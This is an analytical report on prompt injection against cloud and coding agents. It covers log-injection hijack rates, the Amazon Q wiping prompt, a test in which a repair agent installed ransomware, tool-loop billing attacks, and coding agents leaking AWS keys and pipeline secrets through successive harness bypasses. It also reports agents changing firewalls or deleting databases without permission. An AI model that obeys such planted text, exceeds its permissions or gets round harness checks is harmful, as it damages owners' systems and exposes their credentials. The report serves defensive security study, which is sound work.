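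Shah reported the result to Google, which replied that bypasses of its guardrails were out of scope for its reward programme "regardless of how serious, creative, or easy the exploit is". Google had paid Tenable for the flaw in Cloud Assist, so it seems to treat an injection that has consequences in a product as a vulnerability and a missed detection as an expected error. Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* is consistent with this, as it says that no detector catches every attempt and describes fixed rules outside the model that limit where data can go. The policy is defensible for a filter that is one layer among several, but it offers little to a customer who has bought the filter as the main defence.

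### How far the results carry

The tools in LogJack accepted any command, while an agent in a real company may have a short list of permitted actions. In that respect the study overstates the danger. Shah wrote all the attacks by hand and did not adapt them to each model, so a determined attacker could probably do better. The study did not test any commercial debugging agents.

Shah's software classified commands as dangerous if they matched certain patterns, such as a change to permissions or access to credentials. Shah calls this method brittle and did not validate it. An innocent attempt to investigate a permission error might match a pattern, which would inflate the influence rate. The hijack rate is more trustworthy because it also requires the command to match the planted one. The harness ended each trial at the first dangerous command, so a model that began with a different dangerous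 command could not request the planted one later.

### Repeated attempts

An attacker does not need to succeed the first time. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$P_n = 1-(1-p)^n.$$

Claude Opus 4.6 requested the planted command in 8.8% of trials. At that rate, the probability that at least one of twenty attempts succeeds is $1-0.912^{20}$, or about 84%.

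For Claude Sonnet 4.6, Shah saw no hijack in 160 trials, which does not establish that the true rate is zero. The upper end of the confidence interval is the value of $p$ at which 160 failures in a row would have had only a 2.5% chance:

$$(1-p)^{160}=0.025 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx 2.3\%.$$

At that rate, the probability that at least one of twenty attempts would succeed is $1-0.977^{20}$, or about 37%. Sonnet's true rate is probably lower, but the test cannot rule out a rate that high.

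Treating attempts as independent is a simplification, and LogJack contains evidence against it. GPT-4o resisted one text in all five attempts and followed another in all five, which would be unlikely if attempts were independent. Much of the variation evidently comes from differences between texts rather than between repetitions of the same text.

This makes a large difference to an attacker. Suppose that three of the 32 attacks always work on a model and the other 29 never do, which gives a success rate of 9.4%, close to that of Opus. An attacker who picks one attack at random and sends it twenty times succeeds 9.4% of the time. An attacker who sends twenty different attacks misses all three working ones with probability $\binom{29}{20}/\binom{32}{20}\approx 4\%$, and so succeeds about 96% of the time. The 84% from the formula lies between these two rates.

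The same problem affects the confidence interval. If repetitions of a text always gave the same result, Shah's 160 trials would contain only 32 separate observations, and the upper bound for Sonnet would rise from 2.3% to 10.9%.

Published tests with many attempts show how far the formula can be off. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates for 1, 10 and 100 attempts from a benchmark by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface, without additional safeguards. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's figures for two later models. The third column of numbers below applies the formula to the rate for a single attempt:

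| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The measured rate is lower every time, and the gap is widest after many attempts. Averaging over situations that differ in difficulty would produce this pattern. If $p_i$ is the success rate in situation $i$, $m$ is the number of situations and $\bar p$ is the average of the rates, then

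$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big[1-(1-p_i)^n\Big]\;\le\;1-(1-\bar p)^n.$$

In easy situations, the attack succeeds within a few attempts, after which only the hard ones are left. The formula therefore indicates a risk but doesn't reliably predict the success rate. Still, a 63% chance of success should worry the owner of an agent that can change permissions.

With logs, an attempt is counted each time the agent reads planted text, not each time someone sends a web request. The formula does not account for the ways planted records and successive attempts can affect one another. The agent could read all 29 records in the social network's telemetry at once, and they might reinforce one another or arouse suspicion. An attacker who sees a repair take effect can use the result to improve the next text, and a defender who notices the first attempt can block the rest.

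### Resistance in the autumn of 2026

The models in LogJack are no longer the newest, and developers report large improvements since. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), the safety report published with the model, says that Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections written by an automated attacker, up from 96.23% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of attacks that worked fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 18 of them for an even chance of succeeding against GPT-5.6 Sol and about 330 against Astra.

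OpenAI had trained Astra against automated attacks of this type, so its own test may overstate the model's resistance. Attacks succeeded more often in a separate test, which used 1,810 attacks that Gray Swan had collected in public competitions. At least one of 15 attempts against Astra succeeded in 8.5% of cases, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A success rate of 0.21% per attempt would have produced about 3% over 15 attempts. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* says of the earlier model's results that such percentages are not the probability of a breach in a real product.

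Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, reports that the model matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in the card. It also warns that, in at least some settings, Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions.

Gray Swan now publishes its own comparison, the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which it pays for itself. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best on indirect injection and that open models were generally more vulnerable than closed ones. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a further result, for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Together with the developers' figures, they give these chances that at least one of 15 attacks succeeds:

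| Model | Chance of success within 15 attacks | Where the figure appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | Anthropic's system card |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | Anthropic's system card |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% | OpenAI's system card |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | OpenAI's system card |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2.3% | Gray Swan's tracker |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.7% | Gray Swan's tracker |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 94.3% | Gray Swan's tracker |

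Only figures from the same source can be safely compared. GPT-5.6 Sol appears twice with different results, presumably because the attacks selected or the model's settings differed. The table therefore can't be used to tell whether Opus 5 is more resistant than Astra. Differences like these are far too small to explain the gap between 2.3% and 94.3% within the tracker, so the choice of model still matters a great deal.

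Reading logs is repetitive, high-volume work, so companies may choose a cheaper model over the most resistant one. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that score for another of OpenAI's GPT-6 models. If it comes from the same test as Astra's 99.79%, attacks on GPT-6 Sol succeed about fourteen times as often. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes this improvement as one of the main changes in Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic released in October for quick, repetitive tasks.

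It is uncertain how well any of these figures apply to cloud logs. Gray Swan's attacks in OpenAI's test covered coding, tool use and operating a computer, and a false diagnosis in an error message may be harder to recognise than the instructions in those tests. Results for Claude Opus 4.6 varied widely by setting. None of 200 attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment, according to VentureBeat, while LogJack's attacks succeeded in 8.8% of trials and a single attempt through a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time. A company that wants a figure for its own agent has to measure it with its own prompt and log format. Shah has published LogJack's texts and harness, which intercepts every command, so a company can test a current model without risking its infrastructure.

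## Destruction and unauthorised use of computing resources

LogJack's harness intercepted every command, so the models it tested could not damage anything. In July 2025, someone slipped a prompt into an official release of Amazon's coding assistant. The prompt instructed an agent to delete files and cloud resources, but it failed because of a coding error. In August 2026, a security company made a repair agent install ransomware on a test shop.

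Both attacks aimed at destruction, and neither depended on stealing data. Destruction played little part in the attacks on Claude.ai and Gemini. An attacker who controls a cloud agent may also be able to run their own workloads at the company's expense.

### A wiping prompt in Amazon's coding assistant

Amazon Q Developer, AWS's AI coding assistant, is available as an extension for Visual Studio Code, a popular code editor. SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025) reports more than 964,000 installations of the extension since its launch.

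On 23 July 2025, 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* revealed that a recent release of Amazon's coding agent contained a prompt planted by a hacker. Tom's Hardware's *Hacker injects malicious, potentially disk-wiping prompt into Amazon's AI coding assistant* reports that the prompt told an agent to delete the user's files, starting with the home directory. The agent was then supposed to find the user's AWS credentials and use them to shut down machines, empty storage and delete user accounts.

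AWS develops the extension in a public GitHub repository, where anyone can propose a change through a pull request. It used CodeBuild, its service for compiling and testing code automatically. In a bulletin about CodeBuild, AWS (2025) explains that if CodeBuild ran code from a pull request, that code could read the repository's access token from the build machine's memory. The attacker took the token this way. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the token had more permissions than it should have, so the attacker could write directly to the repository. The next release then included the malicious code automatically.

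No language model had been involved up to this point. The build service was an ordinary confused deputy because it had permission to change the repository and ran a stranger's program where that program could take the service's token.

Zenity Labs' *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection* pieced together what happened from public GitHub records:

| Time (UTC), July 2025 | Event |
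|---|---|
| 13 July, 07:52 | A GitHub user files an angry complaint about Amazon Q |
| 13 July, 19:26 | A second account adds a harmless-looking file to the repository |
| 13 July, 20:10 | The first user changes the file so that it starts Amazon Q with the wiping prompt |
| 13 July, 20:30 | The first user changes the packaging script to put that file into the extension, but only in production builds |
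| 17 July, 20:29 | AWS releases version 1.84.0 |
| 18 July, 23:21 | A change to the repository removes the addition to the packaging script |
| 19 July, 03:58 | AWS releases version 1.85.0 |

Because the script added the file only to production builds, AWS's tests never ran the malicious code. Fortune (2025) reported that the bad version was public for two days. By Zenity's timestamps, it was the newest version for about 31 hours, though it may have stayed available longer.

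The attacker claimed to have received administrator credentials after submitting a pull request in late June, but Zenity Labs found no activity by that user in the repository that month. The attacker may have used another account. Zenity also could not tell whether the second account belonged to an accomplice or to a bystander whose work helped conceal the attacker's.

### The authority the agent would have used

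The malicious code was meant to start Amazon Q's command-line agent whenever the user opened the editor with the extension installed. It approved all of the agent's tools in advance and turned off requests for confirmation, so even a careful developer would have had no chance to review commands before they ran.

The attacker had no rights in any customer's AWS account and did not need any, because the prompt told the agent to find and use the AWS profiles on the developer's computer. These profiles are named sets of settings and credentials that developers often keep if they use AWS from the command line. In the blast radius calculation, $r_0$ is therefore the developer's login, so the potential damage varied by victim. It might have ranged from the loss of a student's hobby project to the loss of a company's production systems if the victim was an administrator.

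This was a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they already trust, with a prompt as its payload. It was also an attempted prompt injection, but defences against indirect injection would not have applied because the text would have arrived as the user's own request, as with the Claude.ai link. Source tags would therefore not have exposed it.

The attacker could already run code on the victims' computers, so an ordinary program could have deleted the same things. Using a prompt mainly saves the attacker work, because the agent can follow the prompt's instructions to adapt to each computer, look up commands in AWS's documentation and deal with errors. Unlike a script, the model may also refuse to delete everything its user owns, which gives the victim some protection.

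AWS's later bulletin *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) covers attacks in which a malicious file made the assistant run certain commands without asking. Unlike these ordinary injections, the wiping prompt needed neither an open chat nor a user to have the assistant read a file.

### Why AWS reported no damage

AWS inspected the code and concluded that a syntax error had kept it from running successfully, so it could not have changed any customer's systems. A spokesperson told Tom's Hardware that AWS had "confirmed that no customer resources were impacted."

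Other accounts seem to disagree about whether the code ran at all. *CodeBreach*, by the cloud security company Wiz, says that it ran on users' machines but failed because of a typo. The vulnerability description in Tenable's *CVE-2025-8217* reconciles the two by explaining that the added code ran when the extension started, but the error prevented it from calling the Q agent. The model therefore never received the prompt, so the incident does not show whether it would have followed it.

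Even without the error, there would have been fewer than 964,000 victims, because that figure counts installations over the extension's lifetime and only some users would have updated within the 31 hours. The code also needed the command-line agent, so it could presumably have worked only on computers that had it.

According to Fortune, the attacker reportedly wanted to expose Amazon's "security theater" rather than carry out an attack. Even if that is true, someone who wanted to cause harm could have used the same access, and the attacker told 404 Media that they could have done much more damage with it. AWS's release process did not stop the code, and the attacker's mistake or restraint is what protected customers.

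AWS revoked the token and added protection against reading credentials from the build machine's memory. A month later, Wiz took over another AWS repository in a similar way. A filter meant to let only approved people trigger builds also let some others do so, and the new memory protection did not cover one process. The repository held AWS's software kit for JavaScript, which is part of AWS's web console and, by Wiz's count, present in 66% of cloud environments. Someone with that access could have distributed a wiping prompt, or a conventional wiping program, far more widely. AWS fixed the filter within 48 hours of Wiz's report and found no sign that anyone else had used the flaw.

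### A repair agent that installed ransomware

Straiker, which sells security software for AI agents, went further in a test where the commands did run. *Escape from Pod 9* (Arrucha, 2026) describes an invented online coffee shop, Brewhaus, whose application ran on Amazon's managed version of Kubernetes, software that runs programs in containers across a group of machines. A container keeps a program apart from others on the same machine, and a manifest is a file that tells Kubernetes which containers to run and with what privileges.

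An agent built on Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for using AI models, looked after the shop. It could read logs, inspect running programs and apply manifests in the part of the system that served customers. Its permissions let it create any kind of container, including one with control over the host machine. None of this required a person's approval.

The attack ran as follows:

1. The attacker sent the shop a failed login. The username field contained a false health alert, written in the format that monitoring software uses, and a repair plan with a manifest.
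2. The agent reviewed recent failed logins and took the text for a genuine alert.
3. Following the plan, it applied the manifest, and Kubernetes started the attacker's container.
4. The container's privileges let the attacker take control of the host machine.
5. From the host, the attacker encrypted the shop's files and replaced its website with a ransom demand.

The agent then noticed the outage it had helped cause and tried to restore the shop. It could restart containers, but the attacker controlled the machine they ran on, and a program on that machine undid each repair. Straiker had built the program to stop by itself after 20 minutes so that the researchers could clean up, but a real attacker would have no reason to set a limit.

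Encryption with a key that only the attacker holds has the same effect as deletion unless the victim has a backup elsewhere.

A reviewer would have seen little sign of this risk in the agent's AWS role. Kubernetes has its own permission system, in which the agent's right to create any container amounted to control of the host. Arrucha suggests that an attacker could then take the host's cloud credentials from the metadata service and encrypt storage buckets as well. The host and its role therefore belong in $N(r_0)$ in the blast radius calculation, even if no AWS policy mentions the agent. Straiker kept its test inside one part of the cluster and did not try to take the credentials or encrypt the buckets.

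### How much Straiker arranged in advance

Straiker wrote the shop, the agent, the agent's instructions and the attack, and its post ends by recommending its own product. The result could still be true, but some of Straiker's choices favoured the attacker.

The agent's instructions are the main problem. Arrucha says the instructions described a failed login next to an alert about a monitoring component, the same situation the planted text then presented, and told the agent to apply the repair. The agent was following its owner's instructions as well as the attacker's. LogJack had found that most models became more vulnerable when told to carry out fixes, and Straiker's setup appears to go further than that. Arrucha doesn't name the model or say how many attempts failed. Two Claude models in LogJack never requested planted code of this kind, so the choice of model could have changed the outcome.

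The attacker also seems to have known the shop well. The manifest used the shop's own container image and labels that matched its internal naming, which helped the new container pass as part of the existing system. An outsider would first have had to find out those names.

One web request delivered the injection. Arrucha writes that this is enough, but the attacker then sent commands to the new container and downloaded the ransomware, which gave a defender further chances to intervene. Arrucha also claims that the same pattern exists in every organisation whose autonomous agents have access to infrastructure. This is too broad, because limited permissions, human approval or a rule against privileged containers would each have stopped this version of the attack.

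The test does show that an attack may meet no further obstacle once the model has made its decision. After the agent applied the manifest, every step used permissions it already had or techniques that attackers already knew. Arrucha blames the agent's configuration, not Bedrock or the model. I think that is right about the permissions, but it is less convincing about the model, since a model that refused to install software on the basis of a failed login would also have stopped the attack.

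### Damage without an attacker

Agents can also cause outages without any injection. *Taming OpenClaw* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case involving OpenClaw, an agent that people control through messaging apps and that can run commands on their computer. A user asked for a routine security check, and the agent changed the firewall and restarted services without permission, which made the machine unreachable. Each step had a plausible reason. Tom's Hardware mentions an entrepreneur's report that a coding agent from Replit had deleted an important database for no apparent reason.

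These accidents complicate investigations because a deleted database and a log full of valid requests could result from either an attack or a mistake. The two need different responses, since an attacker may still have access. The accidents also strengthen the case for narrow permissions, because even a company that is confident nobody can inject text into its agent would benefit from an agent that cannot delete the database.

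### New machines

An attacker can also leave the company's systems intact and use its computing resources. The simplest way is to start machines at the company's expense, for example to mine cryptocurrency. Criminals have done this with stolen cloud keys for years.

No published evidence shows that a prompt injection has increased a victim's cloud bill. Some of LogJack's planted commands would create resources, but the harness ran none of them. Straiker's injection made an agent start a new container, which the attacker used for ransomware, but it ran on machines that the shop was already paying for. Together, they make the attack credible. An agent that deploys a container because of an instruction in a log could probably be made to start a machine the same way, if its role allows this.

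An agent without permission to start machines may still be able to increase the cloud bill. Companies often configure Kubernetes to add machines when containers need more room, so an agent that can only create containers could trigger this by creating many large ones.

### Stolen model access

AI models are expensive to use, so access to them is worth stealing. Someone with a stolen cloud key that gives access to a model can run their own prompts or sell the access to others. Security companies call this LLMjacking. As with mining, the known criminal cases come from stolen keys.

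Injection can lead to the same result in two ways. The first is to steal the keys through the agent, as in AgentCorruption, where an attacker could use the stolen credentials to run a company's internal agents at the company's expense.

The second method gives the victim's agent extra work without taking the keys. Many agents connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. An attacker who runs such a tool can put their own task into its answers. The agent does that task along with the user's and returns the result to the tool. *MCP-DPT* (2026), which classifies attacks on MCP, describes the outcome as free, high-quality AI output for the attacker and a higher bill for the user. *Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment called LeechHijack that studied such a tool. Neither paper reports a criminal case.

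The second method is slower than using a stolen key, because the attacker can do work only when the victim uses the tool. But it leaves no login from a strange address, and the victim still gets the answer they asked for.

### Runaway tool loops

An attacker can also run up a victim's bill, without gaining anything, by making an agent call tools repeatedly. The cost grows faster than the number of calls because the harness resends the whole conversation to the model each time, and the provider charges for all of it.

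Suppose the first call contains $P$ tokens and each tool result adds $T$ more. Ignoring the model's own replies, the input over $N$ calls is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(P+(i-1)T\big)=NP+\frac{N(N-1)}{2}\,T.$$

If $P$ and $T$ are both 1,000 tokens, ten calls use 55,000 input tokens and a hundred calls use 5,050,000. At an assumed price of $3 per million tokens, the ten calls cost about $0.17 and the hundred calls cost $15.15, about 92 times as much.

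Zhang and colleagues tested this with a malicious tool in 243 runs across six families of models. The tool returned long but plausible answers, together with a reason to continue, such as a note that more search results were on the next page. They could work out the cost at list prices for 69 sessions with an attack and nine without:

| | Without an attack | With an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Median cost of a session | $0.014 | $0.715 |
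| Highest cost of a session | $0.025 | $3.404 |

Zhang and colleagues also report that one session's total input reached 14,293 times the input of its first call. This ratio overstates the harm, because total input exceeds the first call's input in every session with more than one call, and the ratio is largest when the first call is very short. Cost in dollars is a better guide, and the worst attack cost about 136 times as much as the most expensive normal session. The models were from the generation of GPT-4o, so current ones may continue for longer or stop sooner.

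The cost of an attack depended heavily on whether the model kept going. On Llama 3.3 70B, all nine runs of the most direct attack ended within two turns. An attack that began with small answers and enlarged them later lasted longer and cost far more.

If the harness deletes old tool results to save money, agents can fail tasks that need them. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues deleted earlier results from twelve such tasks, and the agents completed only two with each of two providers. When short summaries replaced the full results, the agents completed ten tasks with one provider and eleven with the other.

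Other studies produced loops in different ways. *Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) changed only the text of a tool server and multiplied the cost of a query by up to 658. The tool still delivered the correct final result, so a user who checks only the answer would not notice the attack. *Clawdrain* (Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attacked OpenClaw through a malicious skill, an add-on that contains instructions for the agent. It reports that the agent used six to seven times the normal number of tokens, and about nine times in one configuration where the task failed. These figures may be closer to what happens outside a benchmark, because the test used a realistic installation and a paid model service.

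The text that starts a loop can look like a careless developer's mistake. In *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026), a tool's description included an instruction to refresh the session after each connection to a database. Refreshing the session broke the connection, so the agent wrote new code, reconnected and broke the connection again.

*OverServe* (2026) used a tool whose description was entirely true. The tool reported whether two counters matched, while background updates kept changing them. The agent made 42 calls, 38 of them to check the status, which the study reports as an 8.4-fold increase. A filter that looks for false or suspicious instructions would find none here.

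The evidence that text alone can cause resource misuse is therefore strongest for loops. The attacker needs no stolen keys, because the agent makes every call under its own identity. One looping session costs little, but a company that serves thousands of customers would pay for many of them. A strict budget per session would reduce the cost, but the agent might then stop before finishing the user's work.

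### Attacks on other people

An attacker can also use a hijacked agent to attack someone else. The traffic then comes from the address of the agent's owner, who has to answer the complaints.

*Beware of Agentic Botnets* (Spira, Cohen et al., 2026) studies how an attacker might take over many agents at once. Users often ask a coding agent to download a project by name without saying which GitHub account owns it. The model then has to supply the owner, and it often guesses wrong for recent projects. An attacker can register a wrong address that models tend to guess and put a malicious prompt there, without needing to know who the victims are.

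The attack succeeded in 20–65% of trials with coding assistants. It succeeded in 40–100% of trials with OpenClaw and two similar assistants, where the user asked for a skill instead of a project. Each figure comes from only 10 or 20 trials. Success meant running the attacker's code in most of the tests and misusing one of the agent's own tools in the others.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran the attacker's code in all ten trials with OpenClaw, although it had never requested LogJack's planted commands word for word. The likely reason is that a log entry is evidence to examine, while a skill contains instructions the user has asked the agent to adopt.

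Spira and colleagues name cryptocurrency mining and flooding websites with traffic as possible uses of the compromised machines. They did not assemble a network of such machines or attack anyone, so they showed only that injection can provide the foothold. Most of the tools they targeted ran on people's own computers. A cloud agent that runs code could give the attacker a similar foothold, perhaps with a faster connection and permission to start more machines.

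The evidence for the four kinds of misuse is uneven:

| Misuse | Evidence for injection | Need for stolen keys |
|---|---|---|
| New machines | Models requested planted commands, and one agent deployed a container, but no published test started machines for mining | The usual route for criminals |
| Stolen model access | Research attacks gave a victim's agent extra work or obtained keys that could call other agents | The usual route for criminals |
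| Runaway tool loops | Several studies caused them and measured the cost | None |
| Attacks on others | Tests ran the attacker's code, but did not go on to attack anyone | Possible, but not necessary if the agent can run code |

### What the misuse could cost

A rough bill for new machines needs three numbers: how many machines the account's quota allows, the price of each per hour, and the hours until someone notices. With $n$ machines at price $c$ for $h$ hours, the cost is

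$$C=n\times c\times h.$$

If an attack begins at 6 p.m. on Friday and someone notices it at 6 a.m. on Monday, it has run for 60 hours. If the company's quota allows five machines with eight high-end graphics processors each, and each machine costs $50 an hour, the bill is $5\times 50\times 60=\$15{,}000$.

The next table compares this with other kinds of misuse over the same weekend. The prices for machines and model access, the quotas and the rates of use are all assumed round numbers. The only measurements are the two costs per chatbot session, which come from Zhang and colleagues' experiment and use list prices.

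| Misuse | Assumptions | Cost over 60 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Machines with graphics processors | 5 machines at $50 an hour | $15,000 |
| Ordinary machines | 1,000 virtual processors at $0.05 an hour each | $3,000 |
| Stolen model access | 1 million input tokens a minute at $3 per million | $10,800 |
| Chatbot caught in tool loops | 10 sessions an hour at $3.40 | $2,040 |
| Chatbot without tool loops | 10 sessions an hour at $0.025 | $15 |

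The first row costs a thousand times as much as the last, but much of the gap depends on the assumptions. The chatbot in the table handles ten of the attacker's sessions an hour. If it accepted 74 an hour and every one ended in an expensive loop, the bill would match that for the graphics machines. A public chatbot without a rate limit can therefore be costly too. So can a chatbot that handles money. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), a study of prompt injection as malware, mentions sales chatbots and agents that trade cryptocurrency, through which an attacker could cause losses that do not appear on a computing bill.

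AWS applies its machine quotas separately in each region, so a role that can start machines in ten regions with the same quotas could run up ten times the amount in the first row. An account with a quota of zero for graphics machines would pay nothing for them, even if the role is allowed to start them.

The cost depends as much on how long the machines run as on the quota. The five machines would have cost $250 if someone had noticed them after one hour. The short life of temporary credentials does not limit this cost, because machines keep running after the credentials that started them expire, until someone finds them and turns them off. Stolen model access through temporary credentials, by contrast, ends when the attacker can no longer renew them.

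## Coding agents that expose cloud keys

The wiping prompt in Amazon's coding assistant relied on AWS credentials stored on developers' own computers. Other coding agents, which write, run and repair software for a developer, can often reach such credentials too. An agent doesn't need its own cloud role to do this, so a company that reviews only its agents' roles will miss the access.

### Where agents find the keys

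A cloud agent gets its permissions from a role someone attached to it, whereas a coding agent on a laptop runs under the developer's login and can usually open any file the developer can. AWS's command-line tool stores keys in a text file in the home directory, and Kubernetes keeps its login details in another. Developers also paste keys into a project's code and forget about them.

Environment variables can also contain keys. A program normally passes a copy of its environment variables to every program it starts, so if a developer sets a key in a terminal and starts the agent there, the commands the agent runs inherit the key.

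Build pipelines often hold more powerful keys. A build pipeline tests, packages and publishes code automatically, and needs credentials to publish a package or update a cloud service. Pipeline services often supply these credentials, known as secrets, as environment variables. An agent in the pipeline may be able to read them even if its only task is to label bug reports.

The identities behind all these keys belong in the agent's blast radius.

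### A coding test with hidden instructions

*The Take-Home Test* (2026), from Mitiga, a company that sells cloud security software, describes an attacker who posed as a recruiter and sent a programmer a coding test. The test contained a working web application, but the attacker had written instructions into files that coding agents read before they start work, and into a comment that is hidden when the project's description is displayed. Criminals have hidden malware in fake coding tests since at least 2023, but this project contained no malware.

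The programmer opened the project in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. They had turned on auto-run, which lets the agent run commands without asking, and they asked how to run the project. The rest took 1 minute and 51 seconds:

| Time (UTC) | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| 14:02:11 | Read the project's files, including the planted instructions |
| 14:02:40 | Opened the file that held the programmer's AWS keys |
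| 14:02:53 | Asked AWS which account and identity the keys belonged to |
| 14:03:09 | Read the programmer's list of Kubernetes clusters |
| 14:03:20 | Listed infrastructure managed with Terraform, a tool that builds cloud systems from text files |
| 14:03:41 | Searched code for more secrets |
| 14:04:02 | Sent what it had found to the attacker's server |

The agent sent the data through an MCP tool that the project's settings had added. The tool's description called it a check of the programmer's setup and listed the AWS credentials as part of the required information. The agent could presumably have sent the data from the terminal too, but the description made sending the keys look like a legitimate part of that check.

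The security software on the computer raised no alert because developers run the same commands every day. The planted text also included an instruction not to mention what the agent was doing. Without auto-run, Cursor would have required approval, and someone who only wanted to start a web application might have wondered why the agent was opening their AWS keys.

Mitiga presents this as a real incident, but it names neither the victim nor the attacker and gives times without a date, so outsiders cannot verify it. Mitiga also doesn't explain how the Terraform command and the search for secrets turned up anything valuable, since both normally work on the current folder, which would have been the attacker's own project. The theft of the AWS keys doesn't depend on this, because the agent read them from the home directory.

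### Why the key outlasts the session

The stolen key belonged to a build pipeline's service account and had no expiry date. AWS accepts such a key from anyone who has a copy until someone disables it. Closing Cursor, deleting the project or replacing the laptop does not disable the key.

Let $L$ be the time a credential has left before it expires when an attacker steals it, and $D$ the time until the company disables it. The attacker can use it for

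$$W=\min(L,D).$$

If the company takes nine days to discover the theft, temporary credentials with one hour left give the attacker one hour of access. A long-term key gives them all nine days, or 216 hours, because it never expires ($L$ is infinite).

Disabling the programmer's login would not have helped either, because the key belonged to the pipeline. The formula can also understate the danger, because an identity that can create users or keys lets the attacker make new ones, which may keep working after the company disables the stolen key. Mitiga lists this among the attacker's possible next steps but does not report that the attacker did it.

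An attacker may not need to take a key. Underhill (2026), in *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents*, reported on 22 July that hidden text in Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for managing software projects, can make a coding agent access sensitive data with the developer's permissions. Suppose a contractor can write in one project, and an employee whose agent reads that project has access to ten. The contractor's hidden text could then make the agent look in the other nine. As in the Gemini calendar attack, the agent is a confused deputy, here using the employee's access on the contractor's behalf.

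### Three vendors' agents in their own pipelines

A developer may see what an agent is doing on a laptop, but often nobody is watching when one runs in a pipeline. GitHub Actions, GitHub's pipeline service, can start an agent whenever someone opens an issue, and anyone can open one on a public repository. A stranger's text can therefore reach an agent running in a pipeline that holds secrets.

Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* describes how Elad Meged of Novee Security, a company that automates security testing, attacked coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. He targeted the vendors' own repositories and default settings so that the vendors could not blame a customer's mistake. He obtained secrets including GitHub tokens and keys for AI models. The reports appeared in late July 2026, and Meged presented the full attacks at the Black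 Hat conference in August. The reports do not mention stolen cloud keys, but a pipeline that updates a cloud service often keeps its cloud keys in the same place as these other secrets.

At Anthropic, Meged attacked Claude Code Action, which runs the company's coding agent in GitHub pipelines. *Elad Meged (Novee Security)*, an attendee's notes on the talk, describes three rounds, with a patch after each:

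| What the harness allowed without asking | Why this seemed reasonable | How Meged used it |
|---|---|---|
| A few Git commands, after 23 checks for dangerous text | The agent has to save its changes | One command had an option that started another program |
| More than 40 commands that only read | Reading changes nothing | The agent read secrets, and the harness published them with its results |
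| Web requests to about 98 well-known sites | The agent needs documentation | The agent's requests changed public download counts in a pattern that revealed the secret |

The second round is the clearest example of two sensible rules combining to cause a leak. The rule that approved reading was safe only if the agent alone saw the result. Another rule published results so that people could follow the agent's work, which was safe only if the results contained no secrets. Each rule broke the condition that made the other safe. A reviewer who tested them separately would have found nothing wrong.

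Anthropic had first said that reading files outside the project was outside its threat model, the list of attacks that the software should withstand, but that it would be interested in a way to leak data. After Meged found one, Anthropic closed the channel that published the results. The agent could still read the secrets, however, and in the third round Meged found another way to get them out.

Meged says the patches helped him: "The patch itself would tell us where the boundary had moved". This is likely to happen whenever a vendor blocks exits one at a time, because an agent with useful tools has many exits. Meged wants harnesses to recheck the earlier approval when a later component uses a result. Keeping the secrets out of the agent's reach would make most of these exits harmless.

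He also criticises bug bounties that pay for each bypass separately, because a vendor can treat each bypass as closed while the underlying weakness remains. He does not accuse Anthropic of bad faith, and he says its fixes were neither lazy nor inadequate.

### Google's ignored list and OpenAI's shared folder

Google used Gemini CLI, its command-line coding agent, to sort new issues in its own repository. The agent ran in a mode that approves every tool call, since nobody is there to approve them in a pipeline. Operators could list the commands they wanted to permit. But according to OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), a public copy of Google's advisory, this mode ignored the details of the list, so an operator who permitted one harmless shell command in effect permitted every shell command.

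Google had also removed the secrets from the environment of the commands the agent ran, but according to the notes on the talk, a command could still read them from the program that started it. Google gave the flaws the maximum severity of 10.0 and changed the software in April. The software now enforces the list, and in pipelines it no longer automatically trusts a project's own settings files. The second change could break customers' existing workflows, which suggests that Google saw a design problem rather than an isolated bug.

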